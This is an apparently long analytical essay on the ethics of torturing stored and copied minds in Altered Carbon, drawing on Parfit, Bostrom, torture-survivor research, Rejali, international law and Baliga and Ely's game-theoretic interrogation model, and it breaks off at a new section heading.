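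Knight (2019), in *Killing Science Fiction*, argues that nobody can copy or repeat a conscious state. One of the puzzles Knight hopes to get rid of involves a psychopath who says he has made an exact copy of you and will torture it unless you pay him. In the puzzle, you should pay unless you are certain that you are not the copy.

Knight assumes that consciousness depends entirely on some physical state. In quantum mechanics, a measurement leaves a lasting correlation between the things involved, so a physical state carries a record of past measurements. Nobody can reproduce such a state just by measuring its parts and assembling similar ones, because the new parts would lack that history. Knight concludes that every conscious state uniquely determines its history from an earlier one, and calls this the Unique History Theorem. If the theorem is true, consciousness is not an algorithm and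 no digital computer can run a person's mind, so the Wei Clinic could not torture Kovacs by running his mind on a machine.

The argument is weakest in its step from physical states to conscious ones. Knight allows that many different physical states might produce the same conscious state. Two brains with different quantum histories could then feel the same, unless those histories always make a difference to experience. People forget most of what happens to them, so it is not obvious why experience should preserve such a detailed record of the brain's past. The theorem also gives little reason to think that re-sleeved people in the novel's physical world can't feel pain. They have living brains, and could presumably still be in pain even if their minds were only imperfect imitations of earlier ones.

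### Does forgetting cancel the harm?

Morgan's argument about karma treats a forgotten life as somebody else's. Parfit tests whether forgotten pain still matters to the person who went through it. He imagines an operation for which patients can't have an anaesthetic because they have to cooperate with the surgeon. It is so painful that doctors afterwards give them a drug to remove their memory of the last few hours. Parfit wakes up in hospital, unsure whether he has had his operation. The nurse knows that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. He hopes he had the ten-hour operation, and he expects most people would hope the same.

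The patient's relief comes from the ten hours of pain being over and has little to do with his having forgotten them. Parfit tests this by changing the case so that the patient does remember being in pain. Now he has either had five hours of pain and is finished, or has had two hours and has one more to come. He still prefers to have had the five hours. In the original case, a patient who learned that he had an hour of surgery ahead would also be frightened, although he knew that he would forget it.

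Parfit adds the example of a dying person who learns that their death will be painful. They won't live to remember the pain, but they still have reason to be concerned about it. A prisoner facing torture today is in much the same position if their captor will restore them from an old backup tonight.

Parfit reports that some writers think a person can ignore future pain if they will have no memories during it and will not remember it afterwards. For these writers, this "double dose of amnesia" is as good as an anaesthetic. Parfit calls the claim controversial, and Williams's second version is a direct argument against it. Even if true, the claim would not excuse a captor who restarts victims from backups, because the victim knows who they are and what they stand to lose throughout the session and forgets only afterwards.

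In *Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit says that if time really passes, we may have good reason to care less about pain that is over. He is inclined to think that "now" is no more objective than "here", which supports caring equally about past and future suffering. A restored prisoner would then have as much reason to mind yesterday's torture as tomorrow's. Few people feel this way, as Parfit's hospital cases show, but the pain was equally bad whether or not time really passes.

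Erasing the memory of torture can prevent its aftermath. A prisoner who remembers nothing does not dread the next session or have nightmares about the last one, and is spared any trauma that depends on the memory. These lasting effects can be a large part of the harm. In the series, they are most of what Poe has to treat in Lizzie Elliot. If a captor erases a session, the victim's later life may go much better, but the session itself was just as painful.

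Erasure can also add another harm, because people need their memories to act on what they know. Parfit describes being awake for hours that he will not remember the next morning. If he makes a decision then, he has to write himself a letter, as if to another person, and leave it where he will find it. He once found one under his razor. Bancroft could have left himself a letter before he erased his last two days, but he did not want to know. A prisoner in virtual might badly want to leave a warning, but the captor controls everything in the room and can delete the warning.

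### Does a second identical run add suffering?

It is unclear whether a captor who runs the same torture session twice causes twice as much suffering. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification. He separates this question from personal identity, because people could agree on how many experiences there are and still disagree about how many people there are.

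Bostrom defends Duplication, partly on moral grounds. If Unification is true, copying a brain that is in severe pain adds no pain, so there is no objection to the copying on the grounds of added pain. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torture could become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere else.

This is more pressing, he points out, because the universe may well be infinite. If it is, chance processes have almost certainly produced every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any pain, because every possible pain already exists. An infinite universe also raises a difficulty for Duplication, since adding one more pain to infinitely many doesn't make the total any larger. But under Duplication, the torturer has at least caused a pain that would not otherwise have occurred.

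Another argument, from Bostrom, is that counting identical experiences only once would make measurements useless as evidence. Scientists have measured the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. In a universe containing every possible observation, some observers will mistakenly read 3.1, but correct readings should be far more common. If identical experiences counted only once, correct and mistaken readings would be equally common.

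Bostrom could find only one explicit defender of Unification, Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical signals. A surgeon exchanges them piece by piece until all their matter has changed places, but at no step does a person who began at one end move to the other. Zuboff infers that the person was at both ends all along, and goes on to argue that there is only one person in all conscious life. Bostrom replies that the exchange poses no problem if there were two matching experiences at every moment, one for each brain. This seems right, but it answers only Zuboff's argument. Someone could still favour Unification because nothing in either experience distinguishes it from the other.

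Bostrom also asks when copying produces a second experience. Assuming for the sake of argument that a computer can have a mind, he imagines splitting one lengthwise, wire by wire. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle of each wire changes nothing. Once insulation runs along that line, the two halves could respond differently to different inputs, and he thinks there are then two minds, even if their inputs never differ. A captor who ran a prisoner on two separate machines would therefore be torturing two victims, whereas thickening the wires of one machine would still leave one victim.

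He also argues that the amount of experience can be a fraction. If a computer's parts work only with some probability but happen to get every step right, any exact level of reliability at which a mind appears would be arbitrary. He suggests that such a machine might support, say, 0.85 of a mind. Its pain would feel no milder, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do. He grants that one could instead say it is indeterminate whether the mind exists.

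### A hundred days of torture

Suppose a captor has the recording of a prisoner who, like Sarah, has no living body. The captor runs ten torture sessions, each lasting ten days for the victim. The captor can run them as a restart with memory, as restarts from one backup, or as ten parallel copies. In the last two arrangements, the captor follows the same script every time and the program contains no randomness, so all ten sessions are exactly alike. After the last session, the captor leaves whoever is still running as they are.

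| What counts | Restart with memory | Restart from one backup | Ten parallel copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pain (Duplication) | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| All pain, with exact duplicates counted once (Unification) | 100 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Only pain that someone still remembers | 100 days | 10 days | 100 days |
| Pain the prisoner should dread beforehand, if relation R matters | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
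| Pain that is hers, if identity cannot branch | 100 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| Pain that is hers, if she is a living animal | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| All pain, if no computer can be conscious | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| Who remembers at the end | One person, 100 days | One person, 10 days | Ten people, 10 days each |

Some of the zeros mean only that someone else feels the pain. An animalist can agree that the simulation is full of suffering and deny that the original prisoner feels any of it. The zeros for branching arise because ten victims have an equal claim to be her and they cannot all be her. A more lenient rule might forbid only branches that exist at the same time, which would make the hundred days from the backup hers. Under either rule, she would feel the pain of a single torture but none of the pain of ten parallel ones, which is a good reason to agree with Parfit that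 she should not rely on such a rule.

The row for remembered pain is hardest to defend, because the captor could lower its figures without reducing anyone's suffering during the sessions. Restoring the prisoner once more from the original backup would reduce the first two figures to zero, and deleting all ten copies would reduce the third to zero.

Unification gives a low count only while the sessions match exactly. If the captor changes the first question in every session, the victims have different experiences from then on. Suppose the sessions are identical for the first k days and different afterwards. Unification counts the shared days once and the rest ten times:

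k + 10 × (10 − k) = 100 − 9k

The total is 91 days of suffering if the questions start to differ after one day, and 19 if they differ only on the last day. If they differ from the start, it is 100, as on Bostrom's view. A random-number generator in the simulation could have the same effect as different questions, so the amount of suffering might depend on a programmer's choice that none of the victims would ever notice.

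An interrogator would have little reason to run identical sessions, because without randomness the prisoner would give the same answers to the same questions. Unification would therefore make little difference to the clinic's business. It would matter most when a captor wants to punish the prisoner and leaves the machine running in a loop.

The figure of 100 for a restart with memory may also be too high if Unification is true. Parfit suggests that severe pain could fill a person's mind so completely that they would not notice losing their memories. If so, the most intense moments of the third session might feel exactly like those of the seventh, and Unification would count them only once.

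The table also uses subjective days, as the victim feels them. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* leaves open whether the duration of an experience should be measured in subjective or objective time. At the full speed that fans give for virtual, a hundred days of torture would take nine or ten hours outside. If objective time is the right measure, time compression makes torture much less bad than it feels, which is hard to accept because the victim still lives through every day. Splitting the hundred days between ten parallel copies would take under an hour, though their separate running times would still add up to nine or ten. If all ten copies ran on the unreliable machines Bostrom describes, each supporting 0.85 of a mind, the total would be only 85 subjective days even on his own view.

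### What people say when researchers ask them

Williams and Parfit both rely on what seems obvious to them, but it might not seem obvious to others. The philosophers Nichols and Bruno (2010) put such cases to ordinary people in *Intuitions about personal identity*. They found that, as Williams had suggested, the framing affected whether people thought a person could survive without their psychological characteristics.

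*How Many of Us are There?*, a chapter by Tierney, Howard, Nichols and colleagues, describes the surveys. In one, the researchers asked participants what is required for a future person to be the same person as them. More than 70 per cent mentioned psychological factors such as memory or personality. The researchers then asked whether a future person could be them without any of their memories, and more than 80 per cent disagreed that this was possible. In another survey, participants imagined surgery that would permanently remove their thoughts, memories and personality traits, followed by a series of painful injections. They "overwhelmingly agreed" with the statement "you will feel the pain".

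The chapter doesn't give the number of people in these surveys or an exact percentage for the last one. The wording may also have influenced the result. Like Williams's captor, the researchers called the victim "you" throughout, so a participant who thought the surgery would end their existence had to reject the question's wording.

The chapter also reports a study with a scenario closer to re-sleeving. Rips and colleagues (2007) told participants that doctors had put a man's brain into a robot. Participants tended to say he was still the same man only if the brain had kept his memories. This agrees with the series, in which characters recognize each other by what they remember, but it is hard to reconcile with the answers about the injections.

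Tierney and colleagues looked for the same split with a different method. Participants read a short text saying either that people's core identity changes greatly around the end of college or that it stays much the same, and then answered questions about pain or punishment. In the pain experiment, 132 people said how anxious they would be about a root canal in a week or in a year. They were more anxious about the nearer appointment, but the text about identity had no significant effect (p = 0.71).

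In the punishment experiment, 182 people imagined that someone had just discovered they had cheated in an exam. Those who had read that identity changes thought they deserved less punishment if the cheating had happened a year earlier, but not if it had happened a week earlier (p < 0.01 for the interaction between text and timing). People seem to share a little of Morgan's feeling that it is unfair to punish someone for what an earlier self did, yet still expect to feel a future self's pain.

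The punishment result is the stronger of the two. The root-canal experiment had about 33 people in each of its four groups, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested ordinary changes of character after college, which are much less drastic than the complete erasure in Williams's story. Participants in both experiments were recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

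*Folk concepts of person and identity* (2016), a reply to Nichols and Bruno, challenges the finding about memory with new data suggesting that people do not regard psychological continuity as necessary for identity. It argues that people use several concepts when they think about such transformations, and may accept that an individual still exists even when they would no longer call it a person. This account fits the answers about the injections better than those about memory.

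The phrase "the same person" is also ambiguous. *One—But Not the Same* discusses an old example of a boy who grows up to become a general. We might hesitate to call the general the same person as the boy, yet we tell one story about one man and call him "he" throughout. Someone who says that a patient is no longer the same person after losing their memory may likewise mean only that the patient has changed a great deal. Strohminger and Nichols, in *Personal Identity*, report that people think losing a common good quality, such as being nice, changes someone's identity more than losing a very unusual taste. By that standard, many viewers might say that Lizzie Elliot, who was kind before her torture and cold afterwards, is not the same person, but they would be unlikely to think that somebody else was tortured.

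Even if almost everyone gave the same answer, it might only reflect how people imagine the future. Tierney and colleagues suggest that we picture ourselves in pain much as we recall events from childhood, without checking whether our character is the same. This would explain why people expect to feel the injections after losing everything that makes them distinctive, but it would also mean that they would expect this whether or not it was true. According to the chapter, its surveys cannot show that the popular view is correct, and Strohminger and Nichols say much the same about their own data.

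Popular opinion is better evidence about how people would behave if stacks existed. Kawahara's threat works on Kovacs because he believes the mind in the simulation would be Sarah and would feel everything. If most people share his reaction, captors could use the same threat against almost anyone, even if the animalists are right and the real Sarah died in the prologue. None of these surveys covered Bostrom's question of whether torturing an exact copy would add to the amount of pain.

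## What studies of real torture and interrogation show

Psychiatrists have talked to many people whose captors tormented them without causing physical injury or subjected them to mock executions. Their findings, along with historical and economic research on torture, bear on much of what the Wei Clinic does to Kovacs, but not on the restarts themselves, because nobody has died repeatedly and lived to be interviewed.

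### Harm without wounds

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, lawyers in the US government argued that many harsh interrogation methods were not torture because they caused no severe physical pain. *Torture vs Other Cruel, Inhuman, and Degrading Treatment* (Başoğlu, Livanou and Crnobarić, 2007) tested the assumption behind this argument with 279 survivors of torture from the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Most were men, and on average about eight years had passed since their torture. Psychiatrists and psychologists took each survivor through a list of 46 experiences. The survivors rated each experience they had been through from 0 to 4 for how distressing it was and how little control they had felt.

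| Experience | Survivors who reported it | Mean distress | Mean loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock execution | 86 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Burns | 20 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Seeing someone close to them tortured | 81 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Beating | 245 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Isolation | 91 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Threats against their family | 143 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Lack of food | 206 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

Different kinds of physical torture scored between 3.2 and 3.8 for distress, as did 16 of 33 other experiences. Several of these other experiences have counterparts in the story. Kawahara threatens someone Kovacs loves, and in the series Ortega has to find her murdered family over and over.

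The researchers also checked who still had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), leaving out 49 people whose worst memory was of something else in the war. The rate was 45 per cent among the 20 survivors who had suffered no physical torture, 43 per cent among the 44 whose only physical torture was beating, and 60 per cent among the 166 who had suffered other physical torture. These differences could be due to chance. After the researchers allowed for age, sex, education and the survivors' overall ratings of distress and control, each step from one group to the next multiplied the odds of PTSD by 1.41, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.89 to 2.25. Loss of control was a better predictor, with each extra point on that scale multiplying the odds by 1.70 (1.23 to 2.35).

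This is good evidence that captors can do lasting harm without inflicting physical pain, but weaker evidence that physical pain adds nothing. Only 20 people had escaped physical torture, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a doubling of the odds. If physical torture does harm partly because it is more distressing, adjusting for distress would also hide some of its effect. Before that adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.51, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The survivors were also rating events from years earlier, and those who still had PTSD may have remembered them as worse. Başoğlu and colleagues think such errors are unlikely to invalidate the results.

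The finding about lasting harm matters more for the story because it makes it believable that Lizzie Elliot's mind could break down even though nobody had damaged her stack. Kovacs's case is more extreme than that of the 20 survivors because he also feels physical pain and lacks only the injuries.

Later researchers have paid more attention to how methods work together. *A multivariate contextual analysis of torture*, a 2009 follow-up with 432 survivors from the former Yugoslavia and Turkey, found that the experiences fell into clusters, which suggested that captors combine methods to increase their effect. *Beyond torture checklists* (2021) tests a questionnaire that measures a "torturing environment", defined as a setting whose conditions destroy the victim's will and control, instead of counting methods. A real captor has to build such a setting out of a cell and a daily routine, while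 the operator of a virtual one creates everything the prisoner can see or touch.

Morgan's Envoy training also has a rough counterpart. Başoğlu and colleagues refer to an earlier study of political activists who were psychologically well prepared for torture. The activists had endured an average of 291 exposures to it, yet 67 per cent never developed PTSD. Preparation may not fully explain this result, because people who join a dangerous movement may already be unusually resilient. A low rate of PTSD years later also does not mean that the activists suffered less during the torture.

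### Death that does not come

Mock execution is probably the closest real experience to dying in a simulation. Of the 86 survivors who had been through it, 95 per cent called it fairly or extremely distressing. They expected to die but survived. A prisoner in virtual may also expect to die the first time, but once he has been restarted with his memory intact, he knows he will be brought back again.

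That knowledge might make the later deaths less frightening, since Başoğlu and colleagues point to decades of evidence that people fear what they cannot predict. It would also remove any hope that death will end the pain. In *The Syrian regime's apparatus for systemic torture*, a study of survivors' testimony, one man remembers begging a guard to slaughter him rather than continue, so he could still imagine a way out. One testimony can't show how common that wish is, but the research on control suggests that losing that way out would make the ordeal worse.

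The priests in *Woken Furies* go insane quickly. Most readers will find this plausible, but Morgan is guessing, because no study can show what a hundred remembered deaths would do to someone.

### Torture that leaves no marks

The clinic's machine leaves Ryker's body untouched, a result real torturers have long sought. *Torture and Democracy* (Rejali, 2008) distinguishes scarring techniques from "clean" ones, which leave few marks. Some clean techniques go back to the slave trade. An owner might whip a slave, but a dealer avoided leaving marks because they lowered the slave's price. The Wei Clinic sells bodies, so it has the same reason to avoid marking them.

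In the twentieth century, according to Rejali, the main motive became the fear of being caught. Police in democracies turned to clean techniques because reporters and human rights groups were watching them. From the 1960s, authoritarian governments that wanted foreign aid did the same. Rejali used survivors' accounts to chart where and when each technique appeared. By his count, about nine countries used electric torture before 1960, and the number then doubled every decade. Nobody has recorded the use of leg clamps, which break bones, for over forty years. When monitoring collapsed in the former Communist bloc, torturers there went back to scarring techniques, as one would expect if they had used clean techniques only to hide the evidence. *Liberal-Democratic Torture* (d'Ambruoso, 2021) points out, however, that torturers do not always hide what they do.

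Torture that leaves no marks is easier to hide because people want to see an injury. Rejali told Harper's, in *Six Questions for Darius Rejali, Author of Torture and Democracy* (2008), that a prisoner without marks "is simply not credible" when he alleges torture. Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Democracy Does Not Always Improve Human Rights* notes that countries with effective courts may keep torturing but hide it better.

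Clean techniques usually leave some trace. In a 2020 report, the United Nations Special Rapporteur on torture explains that many of them cause swellings or bruises that a forensic expert can document for days or weeks. But in practice, the authorities delay or obstruct the examination, and most complaints are never investigated or fail for lack of evidence.

A doctor would find no evidence of torture on Kovacs, but his captors' machine could hold some. In the series, the technicians watch a chart of his injuries and pain, which gives the clinic a more exact record of the session than any medical report. An inspector in Bay City would have to seize the machine before anyone wiped it. Rejali says he was not at all surprised when the CIA destroyed its own interrogation tapes without legal permission, because organizations that torture start to worry about their own security.

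### Would the law call it torture?

The United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) defines torture as intentionally inflicting severe pain or suffering, "whether physical or mental", on a person. The torturer must act for a purpose such as getting information, punishing or intimidating, or for a discriminatory reason. A public official must inflict the pain, instigate it or acquiesce in it. The definition excludes pain that comes only from lawful punishment.

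The Convention's definition of torture does not mention injuries, or even a body. A simulated burn therefore qualifies if it hurts enough, and nobody has to decide whether the pain is physical or mental. Whether a mind running on a machine is "a person" is less clear, because the Convention does not define the term. The Protectorate's law ties identity to the stack, so it would presumably count Kovacs as a person. An illegal copy would feel the same pain but have a weaker claim to be one.

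Because the Wei Clinic is a private business, what it does to Kovacs is torture under the Convention only if officials know about its work and let it continue. Otherwise it is some other crime, as is Kovacs's treatment of the priests. In the series, the government force that repeatedly kills the rebel Iphigenia Deme in virtual clearly commits torture under the Convention. The Convention also allows other laws to define torture more widely, so a country could include private torturers.

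When the United States ratified the Convention against Torture, it took "mental pain or suffering" to mean "prolonged mental harm". On this reading, purely mental torture would stop counting as torture once the captor restored the victim from the previous day's backup, because no prolonged harm would remain. The committee that monitors the Convention rejected the reading as too narrow. Başoğlu and colleagues also object to it, since it would exclude many severely tortured people who never developed PTSD.

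The Special Rapporteur comes close to discussing the story's technology in the 2020 report, warning that advances in neurotechnology and artificial intelligence may let future torturers suppress a victim's experience or memory of suffering. The Rapporteur argues that a profound disruption of someone's identity or autonomy should not be excluded from the definition of torture merely because the victim cannot recall any suffering. The report also cites a treaty among American states that counts methods "intended to obliterate the personality of the victim" as torture even when they cause no pain. That wording would fit the hospital patient whose mind a black-market agent wipes to make room for a client.

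### Does torture get at the truth?

People have argued since antiquity about whether testimony under torture is reliable. In *Torture*, Friedman describes two Athenian court speeches by the same orator, one claiming that slaves' testimony under torture had never proved false and the other that it was worthless.

According to antidismal's *The economics of torture (updated)* (2009), the economist Roger Koppl argues that torture can extract information only if the interrogators recognize the truth when they hear it and can credibly promise to stop once they have heard it. Koppl thinks governments meet neither condition.

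Rejali's examples support his claim that torturers have trouble recognizing the truth. Sheila Cassidy, an English doctor, told the Chilean secret police everything she knew, and they did not believe her. John McCain's interrogator in North Vietnam threatened to beat him for explaining Easter, because the interrogator was sure that no American could believe in a man who came back from the dead. Rejali adds that organizations choose torturers for their loyalty, which doesn't make them good at spotting lies. Kovacs's bluff succeeds at the clinic for much the same reason. Louise may also have told the clinic's staff everything she knew, but her information would still have been false because Kovacs had lied to her about who he was.

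Torture reliably produces confessions, which is enough for a government that only wants a conviction or a show trial. Rejali mentions experiments by the psychologist Saul Kassin in which jurors trusted a confession even though they knew that it was coerced and that they were legally required to ignore it.

Torture is a poor way to get true information, according to the figures Rejali cites. In the best-documented cases, which include the Phoenix programme in Vietnam as recorded by the CIA, interrogators tortured between 20 and 78 innocent people for every guilty one. After the Czech resistance assassinated the Nazi governor Reinhard Heydrich in 1942, the Germans arrested, tortured and killed 7,545 people, but the break in the case came from a resistance member who went to Gestapo headquarters voluntarily and collected a large reward. Stories of successful torture are also unreliable because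 soldiers who acted on a prisoner's false information may not have survived to report it.

Rejali compares torture with other methods rather than claiming that it never works. He argues that police solve far more crimes when the public cooperates, and that people stop cooperating when they expect the police to torture. An audience member objected that the Gestapo would not have seen 7,545 deaths as a failure, because it caught the people it was after. Rejali replied that a force fighting a hidden enemy has limited resources and can't waste them on the wrong people. His reply is sound for an army, but it would not deter a clinic that only had to pay for the electricity to simulate each extra prisoner.

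The US Senate's intelligence committee reached a similar conclusion about the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects after 2001. In findings published in December 2014, it said that the agency's harsh methods were not an effective way to get information or cooperation. The CIA was known to have used them on 39 detainees, seven of whom produced no intelligence while in its custody. The CIA acknowledged serious mistakes but said that detainees it had treated this way had given information that helped to stop attacks. Its director, John Brennan, added that nobody could know whether the harsh methods were the reason they gave it. Both sides could be right about the detainees who talked, because those detainees might have said as much, or more, if they had been treated decently.

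There is also a biological reason to doubt what tortured people say. The neuroscientist Shane O'Mara argues in *Why Torture Doesn't Work* (2015) that extreme stress and lack of sleep disrupt the brain systems that memory depends on, so an interrogator damages the information he is trying to get. Melzer's *The Méndez Principles*, part of a series on new standards for interviewing suspects without coercion, also cites studies showing that the agony of torture makes people less able to recall what is true. A prisoner in virtual would presumably have the same trouble if the simulation copies the brain's response to stress.

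### Why a prisoner may doubt that talking will help

Koppl's other condition was a believable promise to stop. *Torture and the Commitment Problem* (Baliga and Ely, 2016) uses game theory to work out what happens without such a promise. In the model, an interrogator holds a suspect who may know something useful, and the initial probability that he does is μ₀. An informed suspect has a quantity x of information, which he can give up piece by piece, and the interrogator can check each piece. In every session the interrogator demands a piece and tortures the suspect if he doesn't get it. A session of torture reduces the suspect's utility by Δ and the interrogator's by c, which includes moral qualms, the risk of prosecution and the time he could have spent on another suspect.

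Suppose first that the interrogator can bind himself to carry out a threat and then stop. To get information worth y, he has to threaten y/Δ sessions, so that silence costs the suspect as much as talking. His expected gain is

y × (μ₀ − (1 − μ₀) × c/Δ)

The first term is what the interrogator gains from an informed suspect, who talks at once. The second is what he loses by carrying out the threat on someone who knows nothing. Since only the uninformed stay silent, he has to keep torturing people he knows to be innocent.

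Real interrogators can change their minds after every session, which creates two problems for them. One is that a suspect who gives up a piece of information shows that he is informed, so the interrogator has every reason to demand the rest. Baliga and Ely quote a warning about this from an al-Qaeda manual. A suspect who foresees it may decide not to talk at all.

The other problem concerns a suspect who stays silent. The longer he holds out, the more he looks like someone who has nothing to say. If the current chance that he is informed is μ, and an informed suspect would talk in this session with probability q, then after a silent session the chance falls to

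μ(1 − q) / (1 − μq)

If μ and q are both one half, one silent session lowers the chance that the suspect is informed from a half to a third, and a second, with the same q, lowers it to a fifth. Eventually the chance is too low to justify another session, and the interrogator gives up. An informed suspect knows this and can stay silent until then.

Informed suspects can't all talk early either. If they did, silence would quickly prove innocence, the interrogator would stop, and nobody would have a reason to talk. So confessions have to come slowly, and the interrogator has to go through many fruitless sessions. Marginal Revolution's *Jeff Ely on torture and commitment* (2010) gives a short version of this argument.

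Baliga and Ely show that the number of sessions can't exceed the largest k for which

(1 − μ₀) × [c/(Δ + c) + c/(2Δ + c) + … + c/(kΔ + c)] ≤ μ₀

If the odds are even at the start and a session is equally bad for both sides, the limit is two sessions. The formula doesn't include x, so the limit is the same whether the suspect knows about a stolen car or a bomb. The limit is also two sessions however long each one lasts, so an interrogator who can reconsider every minute instead of every day is limited to two minutes. As the interval shrinks, the value of torture falls to zero.

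A deadline, such as a bomb set to go off at a known time, can reassure a suspect in place of a promise to stop, because if he talks shortly before it, he knows that little time is left for further demands. But the interrogator has to wait until near the end to use this, and Baliga and Ely find that he can do better without a deadline if both sides expect the torture to stop at some point anyway. Without a deadline, however, another outcome is always possible, in which the suspect refuses everything, the interrogator sees no point in torturing him, and torture is worth nothing.

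Paying for information avoids these problems, but only if torture is unavailable. An uninformed suspect costs nothing because he has nothing to sell, and the interrogator has no reason to demand more information than he is willing to pay for. But a suspect who accepts a payment shows that he knows something, and an interrogator who can threaten him will then find that cheaper than continuing to pay.

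*Torture Is Not a Game*, a response to a different model of this kind, objects that treating torture as a contest between two players hides what it is and may encourage officials to use models to perfect it. Baliga and Ely's model does assume that a suspect in agony can still calculate well, whereas many real prisoners presumably talk without considering what the interrogator will do next. The model is most convincing as a reply to people who defend torture by assuming that both sides are rational.

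### The model at the Wei Clinic

Baliga and Ely write about living prisoners. The rest of this section applies their model to stored ones, and none of it comes from their paper.

In Morgan's world, a torture session can have almost no downside for the captor. The clinic's staff have few moral qualms, a simulation leaves no marks for the police to investigate, and holding one prisoner need not take a cell away from another. The formula shows how much this matters. The table assumes a 50% chance that the prisoner has the information.

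| Cost of a session to the captor, as a share of its cost to the prisoner | Most sessions the formula allows | Total if the captor can reconsider every minute |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 minutes |
| One half | 6 | 6 minutes |
| One fifth | 110 | Almost 2 hours |
| One tenth | About 14,400 | About 10 days |

As the cost of a session falls, the limit rises slowly at first and then very quickly, so the prisoner loses any hope of outlasting his captors before the cost reaches zero. Low costs therefore help the captor a great deal with a silent prisoner, but they do nothing to reassure one who is thinking of talking. They also raise the most that the captor can gain, but as long as a session costs anything, the prisoner may still refuse everything and the captor may give up with nothing.

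Baliga and Ely also consider handing the suspect over to a mild sadist, who is happy to keep torturing someone who knows nothing. His threat is believable, so an informed suspect gives up everything he knows, but in each session he reveals only enough to get relief for that session. The sadist also tortures him whenever he isn't giving up information, and a strong sadist tortures without asking questions. In the series, Dimi wants revenge as well as a name, so his prisoner has little reason to think that the name would satisfy him.

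The suspect in the model never dies, so removing death changes less than one might expect. It does spare the captor the risk of killing his prisoner by accident. A living prisoner knows that his body will eventually give out, which puts a rough limit on how long the torture can last. A stored prisoner has no such limit. Whatever he tells his captors today, they can start again next year, so their promise to stop is even harder to believe.

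Extra time also doesn't help a captor who would give up early anyway. Time compression helps him by making his threat more believable. At the fans' figure for full speed, a minute outside lasts about four hours inside, so an operator who checks the screen once a minute has in effect committed himself to four hours at a time. The prisoner can believe that threat because nobody outside could react any faster. A pause button that worked at the prisoner's own speed would make the threat less believable, since the captor could reconsider at every moment.

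The model already assumes that the interrogator can verify what he hears, so checking answers between runs adds nothing to it. Real interrogators often can't verify answers, so such checks would help them. A captor in virtual can also pause the program while someone checks an address, but no pause is long enough to verify a statement such as "I have told you everything".

Restarting the prisoner from a backup helps the captor more. If the prisoner reveals part of what he knows and is then restored to the moment before he spoke, the captor still knows that the prisoner has information, and silence can't persuade him otherwise. A prisoner who understands backups must consider that this may already have happened, so he has less reason to feign ignorance from the start. Each restart also gives the captor a rested prisoner whose memory the earlier sessions have not disturbed, which partly answers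 O'Mara's objection. Restarts don't help against a lie the prisoner prepared before the backup, because every restored version of him will know it too.

None of this protects a prisoner who knows nothing. In Baliga and Ely's model, he has no information to trade for relief, and his torture ends only because it burdens the interrogator. If each session burdens the interrogator as much as the prisoner, and there is an even chance that the prisoner has information, he suffers at most two sessions. If the interrogator's burden is a tenth as large, he could suffer more than fourteen thousand. An interrogator who bore no burden would never have a reason to stop.

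A captor with a backup of a prisoner could also settle whether torture gets more information than polite questioning, which Brennan thought nobody could know. He could torture one copy, question another politely, and compare what they told him. If the second copy said just as much, he would know that the torture had added nothing.

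## What forecasters and writers on future suffering made of the story

In *The Ems of Altered Carbon* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson argues that Morgan and the makers of the series overlooked how employers would use the technology. A machine that lets a captor run a hundred copies of a prisoner would also let an employer run a hundred copies of a good engineer. Hanson had already written *The Age of Em* (2016), a forecast of a society of "ems", his word for human minds copied from brains and run on machines. He watched the first season and read all three novels because people kept telling him that he couldn't be an expert on the future without knowing their favourite science fiction.

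### An economy without copied workers

Hanson points out that a stored mind could do almost any job through virtual reality or an android body. If bodies that look human cost too much, employers would do without them. He expects that these minds would soon take over all work and crowd into a few dense cities, and that the economy could double every month. Twelve doublings multiply an economy by 4,096, so a planet that ignored the ban on copying would outproduce its enemies within a year or so. War is common in Morgan's universe, yet nobody tries this. Characters such as Kadmin copy themselves for small advantages, and some get away with it for a long time, but none sees a way to get vastly rich.

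Hanson is also puzzled that only the rich have backups, which should be cheap, and that most poor people would rather die than live in a virtual world that is cheap, comfortable and realistic. He finds no minor change that would make the setting realistic, and concludes that the story is "a morality play" designed to make viewers indignant at the rich.

The Protectorate's ban on double-sleeving explains some of this, since the penalty is erasure and the Envoys enforce the Protectorate's rule. But the ban would have to hold on every settled planet for centuries, despite how much people could gain by breaking it. Hanson seems right that this is hard to believe, if copying would be anywhere near as profitable as he forecasts. His remark about morality is weaker, because he says viewers resent people who work hard, save and live for centuries, but also mentions that the Meths kill poor people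 for entertainment, which is a fair reason to resent them in any economy.

If Hanson is right, the story's conclusions about torture mostly hold. A captor needs only a recording and a machine to run it on, and Hanson's world would have far more of both. The restarts, the time compression and the threat to Sarah would all work there.

The conclusions that depend on scarce bodies no longer hold. Elizabeth Elliott would not have to wait in storage until her father could afford a sleeve, because he could run her in virtual, as he does in the series, or buy her a cheap android. Kawahara's claim that real flesh costs less than a machine would also be false, so she would have no financial reason to recruit living women for her customers to kill. She might use copies of one woman instead. If the copies feel what the woman would have felt, the killing would continue inside the machine, probably with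 more victims.

In Hanson's version of the future, cheap backups would make people harder to kill permanently but also easier to capture. Most people in Bay City keep their only recording at the top of the spine, where a thief can hardly take it without attacking them. A backup in a data centre is easier to steal, because the thief can copy it and leave the original in place. A labour market for copies would also give thieves a reason to steal them, since a stolen copy of a surgeon could earn money.

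### Protecting a recorded mind from theft

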